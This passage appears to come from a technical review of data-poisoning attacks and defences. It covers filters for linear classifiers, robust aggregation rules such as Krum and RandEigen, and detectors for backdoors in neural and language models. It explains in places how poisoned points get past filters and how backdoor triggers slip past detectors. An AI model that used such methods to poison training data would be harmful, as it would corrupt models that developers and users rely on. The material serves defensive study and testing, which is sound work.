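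All three attacks work with fractional word counts and then round them at random. Rounding tends to increase an email's distance, so the attacks apply the distance limit to the expected squared distance after rounding. On Enron, this correction increased the error caused by the influence attack by a few percentage points. Rounding also scatters the poisoned points, so the attacks include each rounded email two or three times.

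### How much damage the attacks did

With 3% poisoning, the best attacks raised the error from 3% to 24% on Enron and from 12% to 29% on IMDB, whichever of the five filters the learner used. The influence attack raised the error on Dogfish from 1% to 8% and hardly affected MNIST-1-7. On Enron, 1% poisoning, or about 41 emails, raised the error to 13%.

The next table compares the methods at 3% poisoning, with the filter's boundary fixed in advance on clean data. The times are how long each attack took to reach 17% error on Enron.

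| Attack | Enron error | IMDB error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | 18.3% | too slow to run | 286 minutes |
| KKT | 22.5% | 27.8% | 27 seconds |
| Min-max | 23.7% | 29.2% | 28 minutes |

The KKT attack ran on two processor cores, while the influence attack also had a graphics card. The time for the min-max attack covers only its first decoy, which already gave an error of 23.0%. The influence attack achieves a higher error, about 21%, when it updates the filter as it runs than when it doesn't.

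The min-max attack also works with more than two classes, because it chooses the label of each point it adds. On all ten MNIST digits, it raised the error of an SVM from 7.5% to 13.7% with a training-loss filter and to 15.2% with a sphere filter.

Even an adaptive attack gives only a lower limit on the possible damage, because another attack may do more. When Koh and colleagues ran the influence attack on MNIST-1-7 with 30% poisoning and let it update the filter, the error rose by 7.5 percentage points. Steinhardt and colleagues had raised it by 39 points at the same fraction, with a method built to rotate the slab.

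### When stronger regularisation helps the attacker

Raising $\lambda$ looks like a defence, but on Enron with a sphere filter it generally increased the damage, because a heavily regularised model cannot fit both the clean and the poisoned points. An extreme case shows how this works. If $\lambda$ is so large that no point reaches a score of 1, every point keeps pulling at full strength and the SVM's weights are

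$$\theta = \frac{1}{\lambda n}\sum_i y_i x_i.$$

When the classes are the same size, this vector points along the line between the class averages. The SVM now depends directly on these averages, which a modest number of points can shift in high dimensions.

Take the earlier example with 10,000 features, in which the attacker adds three points for every 100 clean positive ones, far out along an irrelevant second feature. A weakly regularised SVM can fit them with a weight of at most 0.01 on that feature, which hardly affects clean inputs. In the extreme case, the second feature gets about one and a half times the weight of the first, and the error rises from 16% to 29%. (In this example $\lambda$ would have to exceed about 150, far above any value that Koh and colleagues used.)

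The result on Enron also suggests that the attacks do not depend on overfitting, because more regularisation would have weakened them if they did. But the effect of changing the regularisation varied with the filter and the attack. Stronger regularisation could make the training-loss filter more effective, because some poisoned points that the original model fitted well had a high loss under the more regularised model. When the learner reduced $\lambda$ from 0.09 to 0.009 and used a sphere filter, the error from the influence attack fell below 10%, while the min-max attack still caused 22% error.

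*Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning* (2023), however, reports that regularisation significantly reduced the damage when the learner chose its strength using a small trusted validation set. This is compatible with Koh and colleagues' finding, because they varied $\lambda$ while the poisoned points stayed the same, whereas a learner with trusted data can see which value works best under attack. Without such data, a defender has no good reason to expect that raising $\lambda$ will help.

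### When the attacker has the wrong model

Koh and colleagues also tested what happens when the attacker makes wrong assumptions about how the learner trains. In one test, the learner stopped after a single pass through the data, before reaching the exact minimum. In another, the learner used logistic loss, a smooth function similar to the hinge loss the attacker had prepared for.

All three attacks stayed effective against four of the filters, but the training-loss filter significantly reduced the damage. An attacker can get past that filter only by predicting which points the trained model will fit, and an attacker who assumes the wrong loss function or training method gets that prediction wrong. Sphere and slab scores don't depend on the trained model, so an attacker can evade those filters without predicting what it will fit.

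This makes the training-loss filter more useful against outsiders than the main results suggest. The filter is still not dependable, because an attacker unsure about the learner can leave a safety margin by aiming for a lower loss on its poisoned points, as Koh and colleagues recommend. Across all the mismatches, the min-max attack generally held up best and the influence attack worst.

### How much the attacker's advantages matter

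The most serious objection to these results is that the attacker knows the test data. The influence attack directly maximises the loss on the test set, and the decoy parameters come from test points with flipped labels, so part of the measured damage may be specific to those points.

Suya and colleagues saw this problem in their unfiltered Dogfish tests even at 0.1% poisoning, which is about two images. The test error rose from 0.8% to 9.5%, but the error on clean training images was only 0.8%. They blame the small number of images and the large number of features. Their result casts doubt on the 8% that Koh and colleagues report for Dogfish. An attack on IMDB has much less opportunity to exploit the peculiarities of individual test reviews, because there are 25,000 of them.

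Suya and colleagues also criticise both earlier studies for generating some invalid poisoned points. This objection could apply to the Dogfish attacks, because there may be no photograph that produces the feature values they used. It doesn't show that the filters work on Enron, because Suya and colleagues' own attacks did even more damage there with sphere and slab filters in place.

Running the filters one at a time may have slightly favoured the attacker. Random rounding pushes some poisoned emails over one filter's limit and others over another's, so using all five filters together would catch more of them. The gain would probably be small, because the attacks are already designed to pass every filter at once.

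The attacker's control over the inputs matters much more. Koh and colleagues tested an attack that could only choose emails from the test set, flip their labels and add them to the training data. It selected emails that the clean model would get wrong under the new label and the poisoned model would get right. With 3% poisoning and against only a sphere filter, it raised the error on Enron by about 2 percentage points, compared with 15 to 20 for the attacks that also designed the emails. A company whose users can label messages but not write them therefore faces a much smaller threat. The strong attacks also need control of the labels, so they do not apply directly where a trusted person labels every contribution.

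### Stealthy attacks on regression

Regression predicts a number, so an attacker can shift each label slightly where a classification attacker would have to flip it. In *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues study an attacker who balances damage against the risk of detection. The attacker chooses points that maximise

$$\alpha\, L(\hat\theta) - (1-\alpha)\, R,$$

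where $L$ is the model's error on clean validation data, $R$ measures how suspicious the poisoned points look, and $\alpha$ runs from 0 (only stealth matters) to 1 (only damage matters). The researchers rescale the two terms so that neither dominates.

To calculate $R$, they take the clean regression line and shift one copy up and another down by $\sigma$, the typical error of a clean point. They then multiply the poisoned points' losses under the two shifted lines. For a single point at distance $r$ from the clean line, this gives

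$$R = \frac{(r^2 - \sigma^2)^2}{4},$$

which is lowest when $r = \sigma$. A stealthy point therefore has about the same error as an ordinary noisy one. It does harm because the attacker can place many such points on the same side of the line.

A simplified example shows why filtering by error can then backfire. Suppose 30 of 100 training points are poisoned, and all 30 lie exactly $\sigma$ above the true line, spread evenly along it. The errors of the clean points follow a bell curve.

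1. Training on everything moves the line up by $0.3\sigma$. The poisoned points are now only $0.7\sigma$ from it.
2. About half of the clean points are farther away than that. A filter that discards the 40 largest errors removes about 35 clean points and 5 poisoned ones.
3. Most of the discarded clean points lay below the line, where they were holding it down. Training on the remaining points moves the line up to about $0.57\sigma$, almost twice as far from the truth as without a filter.

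The experiments used four datasets, covering loan interest rates, heart disease, house prices and appliance energy use, with 253 to 9,868 training points and 13 to 88 features. Poisoned points replaced clean ones and made up 0% to 45% of the training data. Each result is an average over ten random splits. The researchers tested three main defences: TRIM, which repeatedly trains on the points with the smallest errors; SEVER, which removes points with unusual gradients; and regression with the Huber loss. They set the defences that discard data to reject 40% of the points.

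When the attacker cared mostly about stealth ($\alpha = 0.1$), most defences left the model with a larger error than no defence. Even when the attacker cared only about damage ($\alpha = 1$), some defences helped only when less than about 15% of the data was poisoned, and made things worse above that. In a separate two-dimensional example, TRIM began to miss poisoned points once they made up about 24% of the data, although the researchers had given it the exact number of poisoned points. Tests on small neural networks gave similar results.

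The 40% rejection rate explains part of this. If 5% of the data is poisoned, a defence that rejects 40% has to discard more than a third of the clean points, which can itself hurt the model. A defender who expected little poisoning would choose a lower rate. The stealthiest attacks also did less damage to an unprotected model, leaving less for a defence to prevent. Many of these poisoning fractions are far above the 3% in the classification experiments, although the researchers argue that an attacker who finds a flaw in one model of sensor could take over a large share of a company's devices with little extra effort.

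The attacker in this study didn't know which defence it faced and targeted an unprotected model. The attacks are therefore not strictly adaptive, and an attacker who knew the defence might do more damage. The researchers also didn't design an attack to defeat their own defence, BayesClean. It estimates how uncertain the model is about each prediction and rejects points whose labels fall too far outside that range, so the defender doesn't have to guess how many points to remove. Against the study's attacks, BayesClean did better than most of the other defences when more than 20% to 30% of the data was poisoned.

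### A test protocol

A defender can apply these lessons by testing their own filter, which requires a dataset that comes from a trusted source and resembles the data the system will receive.

1. Write down what the attacker can do: the largest plausible poisoning fraction, whether it controls labels as well as inputs, and which inputs the system would accept as valid.
2. Split the trusted data into a training set, a validation set that the attacker may see, and a final test set that it may not. The gap between the last two shows how much of the damage comes from knowing the test data.
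3. Record the error on clean data with and without the filter, and the error after random label flips. These are the baselines.
4. Write the filter's acceptance rule as a constraint and search for the most harmful points that satisfy it. The KKT attack is a good first choice for a linear classifier because it takes seconds. If the rule depends on the trained model, as with a training-loss filter, apply it under the decoy parameters.
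5. Turn the result into valid inputs, such as emails with whole-number word counts. Add them to the clean data, refit the filter on the mixture, and train as the real system would.
6. Repeat with at least one other attack, several poisoning fractions and several values of $\lambda$. Include one run in which the attacker has the wrong loss function.
7. Report the worst result. If it is possible to compute a certificate for the filter, report that too, since the true worst case should lie roughly between the two.

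Step 6 can also reveal that an attack is weaker than the best possible one. Suya and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the best possible attack never becomes weaker as the poisoning fraction grows. Several of the attacks they ran on Enron did become weaker at higher fractions, so those attacks were not the best possible.

| Result of the test | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The error rises by more percentage points than the poisoning fraction | The accepted region still contains points with a strong pull on the model |
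| Most poisoned points survive and most discarded points are clean | The detector measures something the attacker can control |
| The error under attack is higher with the filter than without it | The filter removes clean points that were holding the model in place |
| The damage is small only when the attacker has the wrong model | The protection depends on secrecy |
| The error falls as the attacker adds more points | The attack is too weak to test the filter |

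The comparison in the first row comes from Suya and colleagues, who count an attack as effective if it raises the error by more than the poisoning fraction. On Enron, 3% poisoning raised the error by about 21 percentage points, or seven times that threshold, despite the filters.

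## What to add when filtering leaves too much damage

Sphere and slab filters score each point on its own, so an attacker can get past them with many points that each look normal and all pull in the same direction. A defender can search for this combined pull and remove the points causing it, or change the training so that a small group of points has little influence.

### Covariance filtering

In the earlier data with 10,000 independent features of variance 1, an attacker could add 1,000 points to 100,000 clean ones (ε = 1%), all 100 units from the average in the same direction. These points pass a distance filter and shift the average by about 1, but they also raise the variance in that direction from about 1 to about 100.

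Covariance filtering looks for such a direction:

1. Compute the average of the points and their covariance matrix, which describes how much they vary in every direction.
2. Find the direction of largest variance, which is the matrix's top eigenvector. If the variance there is close to what clean data would show, stop and return the average.
3. Otherwise, measure how far each point lies from the centre along that direction, and remove the most distant ones.
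4. Repeat with the remaining points.

In the example, the poisoned points lie about 99 units out along this direction, while clean points rarely lie more than 5 units out, so one round can remove all 1,000 poisoned points and no clean ones.

An attacker can't easily avoid this. To shift the average by $\delta$, a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the points must lie about $\delta/\varepsilon$ away on average, which adds at least $\varepsilon(\delta/\varepsilon)^2 = \delta^2/\varepsilon$ to the variance. If the filter stops only when the excess variance is at most $\lambda$, the remaining shift is therefore roughly

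$$\delta \le \sqrt{\varepsilon\lambda}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 1\%$ and $\lambda = 1$, this is 0.1, however many dimensions there are. Points scattered in random directions can still get through, but they hardly move the average. Diakonikolas and Kane point out that the filter only has to remove the outliers that move it substantially.

They give two versions of the guarantee. If the clean variance is at most $\sigma^2$ in every direction, the error is proportional to $\sigma\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. If the clean data has a known covariance and no more extreme values than a bell curve has, the error is proportional to $\varepsilon\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}$. Neither error bound depends on the dimension $d$, but the amount of data required does. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the first version needs $d/\varepsilon$ data points and the second needs $d/\varepsilon^2$, or 1 million and 100 million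 in the example.

With less data, chance alone makes some directions look unusual. The largest variance along any direction is about 1.7 for 100,000 clean points in 10,000 dimensions, and about 17 for 1,000 points. *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study* (Anderson and Phillips, 2025) describes a common implementation whose stopping threshold would be 1.14 at ε = 1%, so it would keep removing clean points. Anderson and Phillips added a term based on $\sqrt{d/n}$ to the threshold. On simulated Gaussian data, several methods with this correction did about as well as averaging only the clean points, even with very few points. Embeddings from language and image models were harder because they need not follow a bell curve, but the corrected methods could still improve considerably on the ordinary average.

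Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical*, tested the filter on simulated data with 100 to 400 dimensions and 10% outliers. Its error almost matched that of the clean points' average, while the errors of the geometric median and of simple pruning grew with the dimension. They had to tune the filter first, because a direct implementation of the theory often removed nothing. The tuning aims to discard 0.5 to 1.5 times the expected share of outliers, so the defender needs a rough estimate of $\varepsilon$.

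They also added false records to genetic data from 1,387 Europeans, in which the two main directions of variation normally reproduce a map of Europe. The filter recovered most of the map but also removed the records of real people from Eastern Europe and Turkey. Only four people in the data came from Turkey, so the filter treated their records as outliers, just as a distance filter can remove a small group.

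The defender may not know how much the clean data varies. *Outlier Robust Mean Estimation with Subgaussian Rates via Stability* (2020) notes that essentially the same algorithm works without a known limit on the variance. *Contaminated Multi-task Learning with Heterogeneity* (2026) still calls the usual requirement to know the covariance in advance impractical in most cases. Its method estimates the covariance from many related learning tasks instead, which a defender with a single dataset can't do.

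### Sever: the same search applied to gradients

Protecting the average of the inputs doesn't fully protect a classifier, because the labels and the loss also determine how a point affects the weights. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Sever*, therefore apply the search to each point's gradient:

1. Train the model as usual.
2. Compute every point's gradient at the trained weights, and subtract the average gradient.
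3. Find the direction in which the gradients vary most, and score each point by its squared gradient component along that direction.
4. Remove the highest-scoring points, retrain, and repeat for a few rounds.

The theoretical version removes points at random, with higher-scoring points more likely to be removed, and stops when the variance is low enough. It guarantees that the average gradient on clean data then has length at most proportional to $\sigma\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $\sigma^2$ bounds the clean gradients' variance in every direction. If the loss is convex and the weights are bounded, the clean loss is also close to the lowest possible.

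Sever's guarantees are much less useful for specific learners, so its experiments are better evidence for it than its theorems. With hinge loss, the excess loss can be proportional to $\varepsilon^{1/4}$, which is 0.42 at 3% poisoning before any constants. The theorem for linear regression requires a number of points proportional to $d^5/\varepsilon^2$, which is about $10^{15}$ with 410 features and 10% poisoning.

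One experiment used a drug-design dataset with 3,084 training points and 410 features. The attack was designed to make the regression predict zero for every input. At 10% poisoning, the Sever defence had a mean squared error of 1.42, compared with 1.51 to 2.33 for the other defences and 1.23 without poisoning. Most of the other defences did worse than no defence, because they mainly removed clean points.

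On the Enron spam data, Diakonikolas and colleagues used the attack method of Koh and colleagues with 96 settings. At 1% poisoning, the worst attack on Sever raised the error to 7.3%, while the other defences had worst errors of 13.4% to 20.5%. At 3%, Sever's worst error was 13.5% after two rounds of removal. Some poisoned emails had been classified correctly in the first round, so their hinge-loss gradient was zero and Sever could detect them only after other poisoned emails had been removed. With a third round, the error stayed at or below 7.4% for all six attacks that had caused trouble.

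Sever also discards a lot of genuine email. The researchers set the removal rate high enough to catch an attacker who puts every poisoned email in the smaller class. At 3% poisoning, this removes about 400 emails, or about 10% of the data, to eliminate 124 poisoned ones. The rate also depends on $\varepsilon$, which the researchers knew but a real defender would have to guess.

Sever relies on clean gradients having no direction of unusually large variance. The researchers note that real data often has a few such directions, and an attacker could hide poisoned points along them. They reported the attack settings that worked best against Sever but did not tailor an attack to its score.

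### Training on the points with the smallest losses

Trimmed-loss training relies on the final model fitting poisoned points badly. TRIM, a regression defence of this kind, repeatedly trains on a fixed number of points with the smallest errors and stops when the selection no longer changes.

A simple guarantee holds if the defender keeps exactly $n$ points, the number of clean ones, and finds the subset and model with the lowest possible loss. Let $L$ be the average loss of the best model for the clean data. Keeping only the clean points would give a total loss of $nL$, so the chosen subset's total is no higher. At least $(1-\varepsilon)n$ of the chosen points are clean, so their average loss is at most

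$$\frac{L}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

At 10% poisoning, this is only 11% above $L$, but it doesn't account for the clean points the defender discarded, which may have very large losses.

TRIM may also fail to find the best subset. In the earlier least-squares example, 100 clean points lie on a line of slope 2, and the attacker adds the point (101, −303). Ordinary training gives a slope of −2.95. The poisoned point then has an error of 4.90 and every clean point an error of 4.95, so TRIM discards a clean point. Retraining hardly changes the slope, and TRIM stops with the poisoned point still included. Discarding the poisoned point would have given a perfect fit. A sphere filter would easily catch this point, so it makes sense to filter by distance before trimming by loss.

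In the Sever experiments, Diakonikolas and colleagues also tested a filter that removed high-loss points from simulated classification data. With 1.5% poisoning, the error exceeded 30%, compared with 5.8% on clean data.

*Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* also tested Proda, which is designed to find a better starting point. It trains models on many random groups of points, retrains each on the points with the smallest errors, and keeps the model with the lowest error. This helps if at least one group is fairly clean. Like TRIM and Sever, though, Proda mostly did well with little poisoning and badly with more. Another method, DUTI, uses a small trusted set to identify the points that most affect the model's errors. It performed well on three of the four datasets but poorly on Boston house prices.

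### Many models and a vote

Another approach is to divide the training data into separate parts, train a model on each, and let the models vote on every prediction. A fixed rule assigns each point to a part, for example by hashing the point's contents, so adding a poisoned point doesn't move any of the others. Each poisoned point can then affect only one model, however extreme it is.

Suppose 51 models classify an email, and 41 vote spam and 10 vote legitimate. In the worst case, each poisoned point lands in a different part and changes one spam vote to legitimate, which narrows the gap by two. After 15 poisoned points, the vote is still 26 to 25 for spam. A sixteenth could reverse it. In general, if ties count as failures, the prediction is safe against

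$$\left\lfloor \frac{v_1 - v_2 - 1}{2} \right\rfloor$$

poisoned points, where $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the votes for the first and second choices. The floor brackets mean rounding down. The guarantee requires no convex loss, distance limit or clean data, but the training has to be repeatable, with a fixed random seed for each model.

The drawback is that each model trains on little data. With 51 parts, each Enron model gets about 81 emails. Certifying a prediction against $\varepsilon n$ poisoned points takes at least $2\varepsilon n + 1$ models, even if the vote is unanimous, so each part contains fewer than $1/(2\varepsilon)$ clean points on average. At 3% poisoning, that is fewer than 17 points per model, regardless of the dataset's size. At 0.1%, the limit rises to 500, which is enough for many simple classifiers.

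*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) applied this method to neural networks. For at least half of the test images, it guaranteed that the prediction would withstand more than 500 added training images on MNIST, but only nine on CIFAR-10. These are about 0.8% of MNIST's 60,000 training images and 0.02% of CIFAR-10's 50,000. The guarantee is weaker on CIFAR-10 because its photographs are harder to learn from small samples than MNIST's digits.

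### Clipping gradients and adding noise

A learner can also limit each point's influence throughout training. At every step, it shortens any point's gradient longer than a maximum length $C$, adds up the gradients, and adds random noise before updating the weights. This procedure is the standard way to train a neural network with differential privacy, which limits how much anyone can learn from the model about a single training point.

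The same property limits poisoning. In its simplest form, adding one training point can change the probability of any particular trained model by at most a factor of $e^p$, where $p$ is the privacy parameter and smaller values mean more privacy. Adding $k$ points can change it by at most $e^{pk}$, so

$$\text{expected error with } k \text{ poisoned points} \ \le\ e^{pk} \times \text{expected clean error}.$$

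If the clean error is 3% and $p = 0.1$, ten poisoned points can raise the expected error to at most 8.2%. For 30 points the limit is 60%, and from 36 points it exceeds 100% and so guarantees nothing. (The usual Gaussian noise gives a slightly weaker version, with a small extra probability that the limit fails.)

Stronger privacy (a smaller $p$) requires more noise, which lowers accuracy. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi et al., 2016) reports accuracy on handwritten digits of 98.3% without privacy, 97% at $p = 8$, 95% at $p = 2$ and 90% at $p = 0.5$. At $p = 8$, a single poisoned point could in theory multiply the error by almost 3,000, so the most accurate private model had no useful guarantee against poisoning. At $p = 0.5$, one point could raise the error from 10% to at most 16%, but with five points the guarantee would no longer limit the error.

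The noise is especially harmful in large models. If it has a standard deviation of $C$ for each of 10,000 weights, its total length is about $100C$. The sum of 100 clipped gradients could be that long only if they all had the maximum length and pointed in the same direction. Larger batches help because they add more gradients to the sum while the amount of noise stays the same.

Clipping may still reduce the damage from real attacks when the proven limit on that damage is too high to be useful. But it protects poorly against many coordinated points, as the earlier result on clipped gradients in high dimensions showed. Yang and colleagues note that methods that limit gradients often significantly reduce accuracy, and cite evidence that a targeted attack called Gradient Matching works despite differential privacy.

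### Krum and the attack from inside the range

When many machines or users each send a gradient, the server can replace the average, which a single malicious sender can control, with a more robust rule. Blanchard and colleagues proposed Krum. For $n$ senders, of whom at most $f$ are malicious, it works as follows:

1. For each gradient, find its $n - f - 2$ nearest neighbours among the others.
2. Add up the squared distances to those neighbours.
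3. Use the gradient with the smallest total to update the model.

When $f$ of the $n$ senders are malicious, the chosen gradient points on average within a limited angle of the true one if $2f + 2 < n$ and the honest gradients are accurate enough. The accuracy condition is demanding. With 25 senders, five of them malicious, an honest gradient's typical error must be less than one eleventh of the true gradient's length. Each sender can reduce its error by averaging over more examples. The server must compare every pair of gradients at each step, so the work grows with the square of the number of senders.

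*Fall of Empires* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) showed how to defeat Krum without sending anything extreme. Suppose four of 11 senders are malicious and the true gradient has length 1. Each honest gradient has a random error of length 3, and in high dimensions these errors are almost at right angles to each other. The four attackers all send the true gradient multiplied by −0.1.

Krum adds up the squared distances from each sender's gradient to its five nearest neighbours. An attacker has three identical neighbours at distance zero and two honest ones at a squared distance of $1.1^2 + 3^2 = 10.2$, for a total of 20.4. An honest sender's nearest neighbours are the four attackers, at 10.2 each, and one honest sender at 18, for a total of 58.8. Krum chooses an attacker's gradient because its total is lower, and the model moves slightly in the wrong direction. A filter based on distance would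 keep the malicious gradients too, because they are 1.1 from the true gradient, closer than any honest one.

The errors in this example are too large for Krum's guarantee to apply. The same can happen in real training, because the true gradient shrinks near a minimum while the random errors remain. Xie and colleagues argue that limiting the distance between the chosen gradient and the true one isn't enough, because a short gradient pointing backwards can be close to the true one and still increase the loss. Their attack broke the training of an image classifier on CIFAR-10 when 11 of 25 senders were malicious. A similar attack with 12 malicious senders defeated the coordinate-wise median.

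In *Fixing by Mixing*, Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023) replace each gradient with the average of its $n - f$ nearest gradients, including itself, before applying Krum or another robust rule. In the example, every average contains four malicious and three honest gradients. Its component along the true gradient is $(3 - 0.4)/7 = 0.37$, so whichever one Krum selects now points forward on average.

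Allouah and colleagues also measure a rule's robustness with a coefficient. The rule's squared error is at most this coefficient times the variance of the honest gradients. With 100 senders, five of them malicious, no rule can have a coefficient below 0.056. Krum's is about 1.06, ignoring constants, and they prove that mixing reduces it to the same order as the best possible value.

These rules require the poison to come from a minority of senders. If one organisation holds all the data and splits it randomly into batches of 100, poisoning 3% of the points puts at least one poisoned point in about 95% of the batches. Grouping the data by contributor avoids this, as long as an attacker can't open many accounts.

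### Covariance filtering for large models

Covariance filtering can also replace gradient averaging at each training step, but it requires a lot of computation because a model with a million parameters has a covariance matrix with a trillion entries. Earlier practical versions split each gradient into blocks of 1,000 parameters and filtered the blocks separately. This undermined the guarantee because a small shift within every block can go undetected, and across 262 blocks these shifts combine into one about 16 times as large.

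*A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (Lee, Kolluri and colleagues, 2025) introduces RandEigen, which filters gradients without splitting them. It randomly projects the gradients into a much smaller space that approximately preserves the direction of largest variance. It stops filtering when the largest variance stops changing, so the defender doesn't need to know the variance of the clean gradients. RandEigen was about 15 times as fast as the earlier filter with 1,000 dimensions and more than 300 times as fast with over 8,000.

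RandEigen countered ten attacks, including one designed to defeat filters of this kind, and lowered accuracy by less than 2% when there was no attack. Most of the tests let the attacker send gradients directly, with up to 20% of senders malicious. The theorem applies only when less than one twelfth of senders are malicious, and its constants are so large that with 5% malicious, its bound on the shift is about 188 times the clean gradients' largest standard deviation. Lee and colleagues also caution that an attack might succeed through changes too small to stand out at any single step.

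### Choosing by assumptions and budget

| Method | What the defender must assume | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance filter | A rough poisoning fraction, plenty of data, and no dominant direction in the clean data | Loss of small genuine groups |
| Sever | The same, but for gradients | Several retrainings and some clean data |
| Trimmed loss | The number of points to keep, and that the model fits the poison badly | Several retrainings |
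| Voting | Very few poisoned points | Many models, each trained on little data |
| Clipping and noise | Very few poisoned points, for a useful guarantee | Accuracy, especially in large models |
| Krum with mixing | A known minority of malicious senders | Comparing all pairs of gradients at every step |
| RandEigen | A small share of malicious gradients that stand out together | Up to about 2% accuracy and some extra computation |

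For a linear spam filter facing 3% poisoning, Sever has the strongest experimental support. Its worst reported error on Enron with three rounds was 7.4%, compared with about 24% for the filters that score each point separately. The defender should still test Sever against an attack that limits each poisoned point's gradient score, because the published attacks did not. If the main concern is a handful of bad points and the task is easy to learn from small samples, voting is the better choice because its guarantee holds for any attack of that size.

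## Whether the argument carries over to neural networks and language models

Neural networks also learn by minimising average loss, so training still trades off fitting the poisoned examples against fitting the clean ones. But the calculations for linear classifiers depend on a convex loss and a sensible way to measure the distance between inputs, both of which networks usually lack.

### Without a convex loss

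The minimax certificate is not valid for a neural network, because it requires a convex loss and a network's loss is non-convex, with many local minima. Training loss is also a worse stand-in for test loss for a network, because a large network can often fit every training example, including mislabelled ones. Its training loss can therefore be near zero even if it does badly on new data.

Some of the mathematics behind the attacks also doesn't carry over to neural networks. Koh and colleagues' proof that two locations are enough relies on the loss having a single minimum. If an attacker makes all the gradients in a network cancel at a bad model, training could stop there, but it may never reach that model. Attackers and defenders therefore both have to train models and measure what happens. Voting among separately trained models still gives a guarantee, but only against very few poisoned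 points.

### Repetition instead of extremity

Extreme inputs matter less in neural networks. Pixels have a maximum value, and a language model looks up a learned vector for each token, so an attacker can choose which tokens appear but can't make a token's vector a hundred times larger. The one-point theorem for ReLU networks assumes that the attacker can make an input vector as large as necessary, which these limits rule out. Developers usually clip gradients as well, which limits how far one document can move the weights in a single step.

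An attacker can also use many poisoned examples instead of one extreme one. Souly and colleagues found that when they put more poisoned examples in each training batch, the model had to train on more of them before a backdoor worked. They suggest a model may need a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data. Limiting the size of each example does not prevent these repeated updates.

### Measuring distance in learned features

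Pixel distance is a poor measure of how alike two photographs look. Shifting a photograph a few pixels to the left can change its pixel values more than pasting a small patch into one corner. Detectors for networks therefore compare features, the lists of numbers that a network computes internally.

Tran, Li and Madry proposed an early method of this kind, spectral signatures, in 2018. It applies covariance filtering to features instead of inputs. The defender first trains a network on all the data, including any poison. For each class, the defender then finds the direction in which the features vary most and removes the examples farthest along it, before retraining the network.

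This can work because a network with a backdoor has to respond to the trigger, which tends to give the poisoned examples a shared component. Suppose a class has 5,000 clean examples and 500 poisoned ones, and features normally have a variance of 1 in every direction. If the poisoned examples lie 6 units from the clean average, the variance in that direction rises to about 4. If an attacker reduces the distance to 1 unit, the variance is only 1.08, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation.

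*TraceGuard* cites attacks from 2020 and 2023 that make the features of poisoned examples resemble those of clean ones while the planted behaviour still works. The features are also suspect because the network learned them from the poisoned data, just as data-dependent filters compute their class averages from it.

Han and colleagues compared several feature-space detectors on four backdoor attacks, each poisoning 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images. Activation clustering splits each class into two groups and removes the smaller one. SPECTRE robustly estimates how clean features vary, then rescales the features so that poison stands out. FLARE combines features from all the network's layers. The table shows how often each attack succeeded after filtering and retraining.

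| Attack | No defence | Activation clustering | SPECTRE | FLARE | Han and colleagues' filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91% | 4% | 12% | 5% | 13% |
| Wicked-BadNets | 90% | 89% | 90% | 7% | 27% |
| Wicked-Blended | 94% | 94% | 56% | 10% | 46% |
| Wicked-SIG | 94% | 94% | 76% | 7% | 34% |
| *Accuracy on clean images* | *95%* | *90–95%* | *90–94%* | *46–55%* | *93–95%* |

Activation clustering almost eliminated one attack and had no effect on the other three. FLARE stopped all four but left a model that got about half of the clean images wrong. Han and colleagues' proposed filter, which compares each image with 22 verified ones, gave the best compromise, although up to 46% of attacks still succeeded. Two of its verified images were confirmed poison, which gave it an advantage over the others.

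Its features come from a network trained on a separate dataset, so the poison can't distort them. But these features may not separate clean from poisoned data in a different field, such as medical imaging, the example Han and colleagues give. Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness*, also take features from an existing network and train ordinary classifiers on them to recognise poisoned images. Of the classifiers they tested on 176,200 images and three attacks, a support vector machine did best. Their approach needs labelled examples of poison, which a defender facing a new attack may not have.

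Checking features one at a time isn't enough either. Mohus, Li and Yang (2025), in *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning*, study attacks on image generators that change how often two features occur together but not how often each occurs. Suppose half the people in a set of photographs wear glasses, half wear hats, and the two are unrelated:

| | Both | Glasses only | Hat only | Neither |
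|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Poisoned | 35% | 15% | 15% | 35% |

Half the people still wear glasses and half still wear hats, but the correlation has risen from 0 to 0.4. A generator trained on the poisoned set would learn to show the two together more often. A defender who knows the correct rate for every pair of features could detect the change. But 1,000 features form about 500,000 pairs, and an attack could involve three or more features at once.

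### Looking for what an attack cannot hide

An attacker can make each poisoned example look normal, but the examples still have to change the model. *TraceGuard* builds a filter on this idea for datasets of images paired with text. The filter gets features from an existing network, CLIP, and measures relationships across the whole dataset. For example, it checks whether images that look alike also have similar captions, how often a phrase recurs, and whether deleting a phrase makes a caption fit better with those of similar images. It then ranks the examples in several ways and looks for a group near the top of several rankings. The size of that group determines how much data the filter removes, so the defender doesn't have to guess what fraction of the data is poisoned.

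Across 19 attack set-ups, the filter removed on average 98.4% of the poisoned examples and 5.4% of the clean ones. The next best filter removed 46.9% of the poisoned examples and 23.0% of the clean ones. After retraining, the attack succeeded at most 1% of the time in 13 of the 19 set-ups. Adapting the amount removed made a large difference when there was a lot of poison. With 20% poisoning, one attack succeeded 4% of the time after this filter, compared with 97.6% after removing a fixed 5%.

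A high detection rate did not always stop the attack. In one case the filter removed 91% of the poisoned examples, yet the attack's success rate went from 93% to 94%. In a separate test of the same attack, removing every poisoned example cut the success rate to 1.6%, so the 9% that the filter missed had been enough for the attack to work.

The researchers also tested attackers who knew how the filter worked. One altered the poison so that 99% of it passed the filter, but the changes cut the attack's success rate without any defence from 87% to 8%, which supports the idea behind the filter. Another attacker varied the wording of the poisoned text, which cut the detection rate from 100% to 13% and raised the attack's success rate after filtering from 1.6% to 16.5%.

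The researchers varied the poisoning rate for only one attack, and the filter missed the poison at all four rates they tried below 5%. It also removed 5–10% of the data from datasets that contained no poison, and 20% from a clean dataset that combined several sources.

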